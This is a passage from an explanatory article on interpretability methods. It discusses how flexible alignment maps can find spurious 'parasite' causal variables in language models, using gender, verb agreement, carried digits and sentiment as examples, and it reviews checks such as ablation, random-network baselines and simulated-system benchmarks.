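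The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists if the network has both directions, if they aren't parallel, and if the classes are far enough apart. The last condition limits how much the map has to amplify differences between inputs. Suppose the two classes lie at least 2 apart on the discriminative direction, and a push of 1 along the steering direction is always enough to change the output. The map then has to turn each unit of difference into slightly more than half a unit of push. If inputs of the same class differ by at most 0.1, swapping them causes a push of just over 0.05 at most. The output stays the same as long as every state is further than that from the point where the output changes.

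In the proof, a swap within a class counts as a success if the output stays the same. That is right only if the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's, which the listed conditions don't require. This matters for gender and verbs, where the network still outputs "is" after a swap between two women, but the output should be "are" under the hypothesis.

Rotations can't amplify a difference, so using only rotations gives some protection against passing a variable the network doesn't use. In the two-number network, a rotation by an angle θ changes the verb number by sin 2θ, which is at most 1. If the sentence about the man had a verb number of −1.5, no rotation could make the verb plural, but describing the state by g and n − g would give −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, which require the classes to be separated by more than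 the whole range of natural values on the steering direction plus the distance to its threshold.

### Gender and verbs, and carrying the one

For the experiments, the team used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole state, applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates, and swapped one of them. In Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and grammatical number well, they trained such a map to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, even though all the subjects were singular. On new sentences, the swaps strongly shifted the odds towards the predicted verb in many layers, and more reliably than swaps based on rotations did.

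Rotations weren't safe in every model. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 13 and the best of the more flexible maps by about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the figures were about 8 and 17.

The team's other main example is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, unlike the idea that gender determines the number of an English verb. It concerns the one that a person carries from the ones column to the tens when adding 27 and 64. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes this carried one as a target variable, and Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, replacing the base's value of the variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a variable that does this, but the more flexible map found one,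 most clearly in layer 20.

The team's further tests make it doubtful that Llama carries the one, although someone who saw only that score would probably conclude that it does, in a form slightly too complicated for a rotation to capture. Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny for a variable that is supposed to decide the tens digit in many sums.

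They also retrained the map so that swapping whether a sum needs carrying would change the answer by an amount other than 10. With an amount of 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. For every amount from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of the swaps worked. Carrying has nothing to do with adding 3, so the search would apparently have succeeded with 10 whether or not the model carries. The passing score was therefore poor evidence that Llama has a variable for the carried one. Llama may still have such a variable, which the paper says could be represented non-linearly.

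### Who decides that two directions are unrelated

A parasite feature must join causally independent directions. *Parasite Features* does not fully define independence, but it gives two conditions that should usually be enough to establish it. In the data, the directions should concern distinct and causally unrelated features, so that a competent model would process them separately. In the network, moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

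The condition about data again depends on the analyst's hypothesis, because it relies on what a good model ought to do. Researchers often look inside a model because they suspect it does something else. In one of the paper's extra examples, the team used sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map so that the subject's topic, entertainment or food, would control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. On new words, the swap raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label by a factor of about 37. The team calls this parasitic because only the adjectives should matter. But if films got harsher reviews than meals in the training data, a model might well learn to use the topic, and we would have to examine the model to rule that out.

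The carried 1 doesn't meet this condition, because whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 affects the tens digit. The claim of parasitism therefore depends on evidence about the network.

The condition about the network comes much closer to being independent of the task. In the two-number network, we can set gender to any value and see that the verb still changes at zero. This result holds for particular inputs and a particular layer, but it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the network should do. The paper also treats a right angle between the two directions as a sign of independence, which is less reliable. The directions for gender and verb number are perpendicular when we write the state as (g, n) but not when we write it as (g, k), although the network is the same.

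### What other checks can rule out

Deleting the subspace, as the team did for the carried one, can show that a behaviour doesn't need it. But other components may compensate when a variable is deleted, so a small loss of accuracy is strong evidence against the variable but not proof. A large loss doesn't establish that the variable is faithful either. Deleting both numbers in the two-number network would leave it unable to choose between "is" and "are", because the plane contains the real verb number, so the false gender hypothesis would pass this check. The carried one failed it because Llama hardly used either of the dimensions the map had found.

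A map of outputs can separate these cases by showing directly whether the inputs differ along the same direction as the output changes. *Parasite Features* takes the two coordinates from the trained map, moves prompts to points across that plane, and records the output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the classes of prompt are separated along one diagonal while the output changes along the other, and the prompts lie in an area where the output stays the same. But most of the plane may consist of unnatural states, and plotting is only practical for about two dimensions.

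A high score may also come from the method, regardless of what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Maxime Méloux and his co-authors got a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe that predicted the sentences' sentiment better than chance. They propose running every method on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network scores significantly higher. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

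The same comparison detects unrestricted non-linear maps, which can succeed on random networks. But the paper calls this comparison "a very low bar", and parasite features may well pass it. Training creates the steering direction for verb number, so a search that exploits that direction could score much better in the trained model than in a random copy.

Testing on new examples is also a weaker check than it seems. Wu and colleagues recommend such a test, and the sentiment map passed it with nouns and adjectives absent from its training data. It passed because the search had joined two directions that both work for new words. A harder test would change the task. If Llama has a variable for the carried one, we might expect the same swap to work without retraining in sums with three digits or with numbers written as words. Failure would suggest that the map captured something specific to one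 kind of prompt, but it could also mean that the model has separate mechanisms for different formats. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which tasks a real variable should serve.

The remaining approach is to try the tests on systems whose workings are already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a program, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. They wrote the alignment maps by hand and compared more than thirty measures. They also built six small cases, each with a deliberate error in its explanation, and IIA detected only two.

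In one case that IIA missed, the system doubles its input and adds 3. The faulty explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of the result, and adds 3. If we copy each one's intermediate value from a run with input 5, the system holds 10 and the explanation holds 15, but both output 13. Their outputs differ only if we set both intermediate values to the same number. If both are set to 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. A researcher willing to recode variables may not consider this a serious error, since 10 and 15 could be two names for the same value.

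In another case, which is harder to excuse, the output normally equals an intermediate value m, which is 0 or 1, but is always 1 if two further variables, a and b, differ. They never differ in normal runs, so the explanation leaves them out. Swapping m cannot reveal this hidden path, so a measure has to disturb a and b to find it. The team's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages the mismatch between system and explanation over many interventions, including random changes to variables the explanation ignores, such as a and b. It detected all six errors, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. However, only two of the ten larger systems contain ignored variables, so the evidence for this part of the measure comes mainly from the small cases.

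Méloux and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't stop an analyst from making the alignment map complicated enough to pass. This limits its use for parasite features, where the problem lies in the map. In the two-number network, changing the ignored variables still separates the spurious explanation from the correct one. In the spurious explanation, g decides the verb and k is irrelevant. If we set k to 1 in the sentence about the man, the verb number becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the verb turns plural, so k matters and the explanation fails. The correct explanation, in which n decides the verb and g is irrelevant, passes the same test. In a language model, every explanation ignores thousands of coordinates, and large random changes to them would disrupt almost any behaviour. The analyst would have to limit the changes to values that occur naturally, which again requires choosing inputs.
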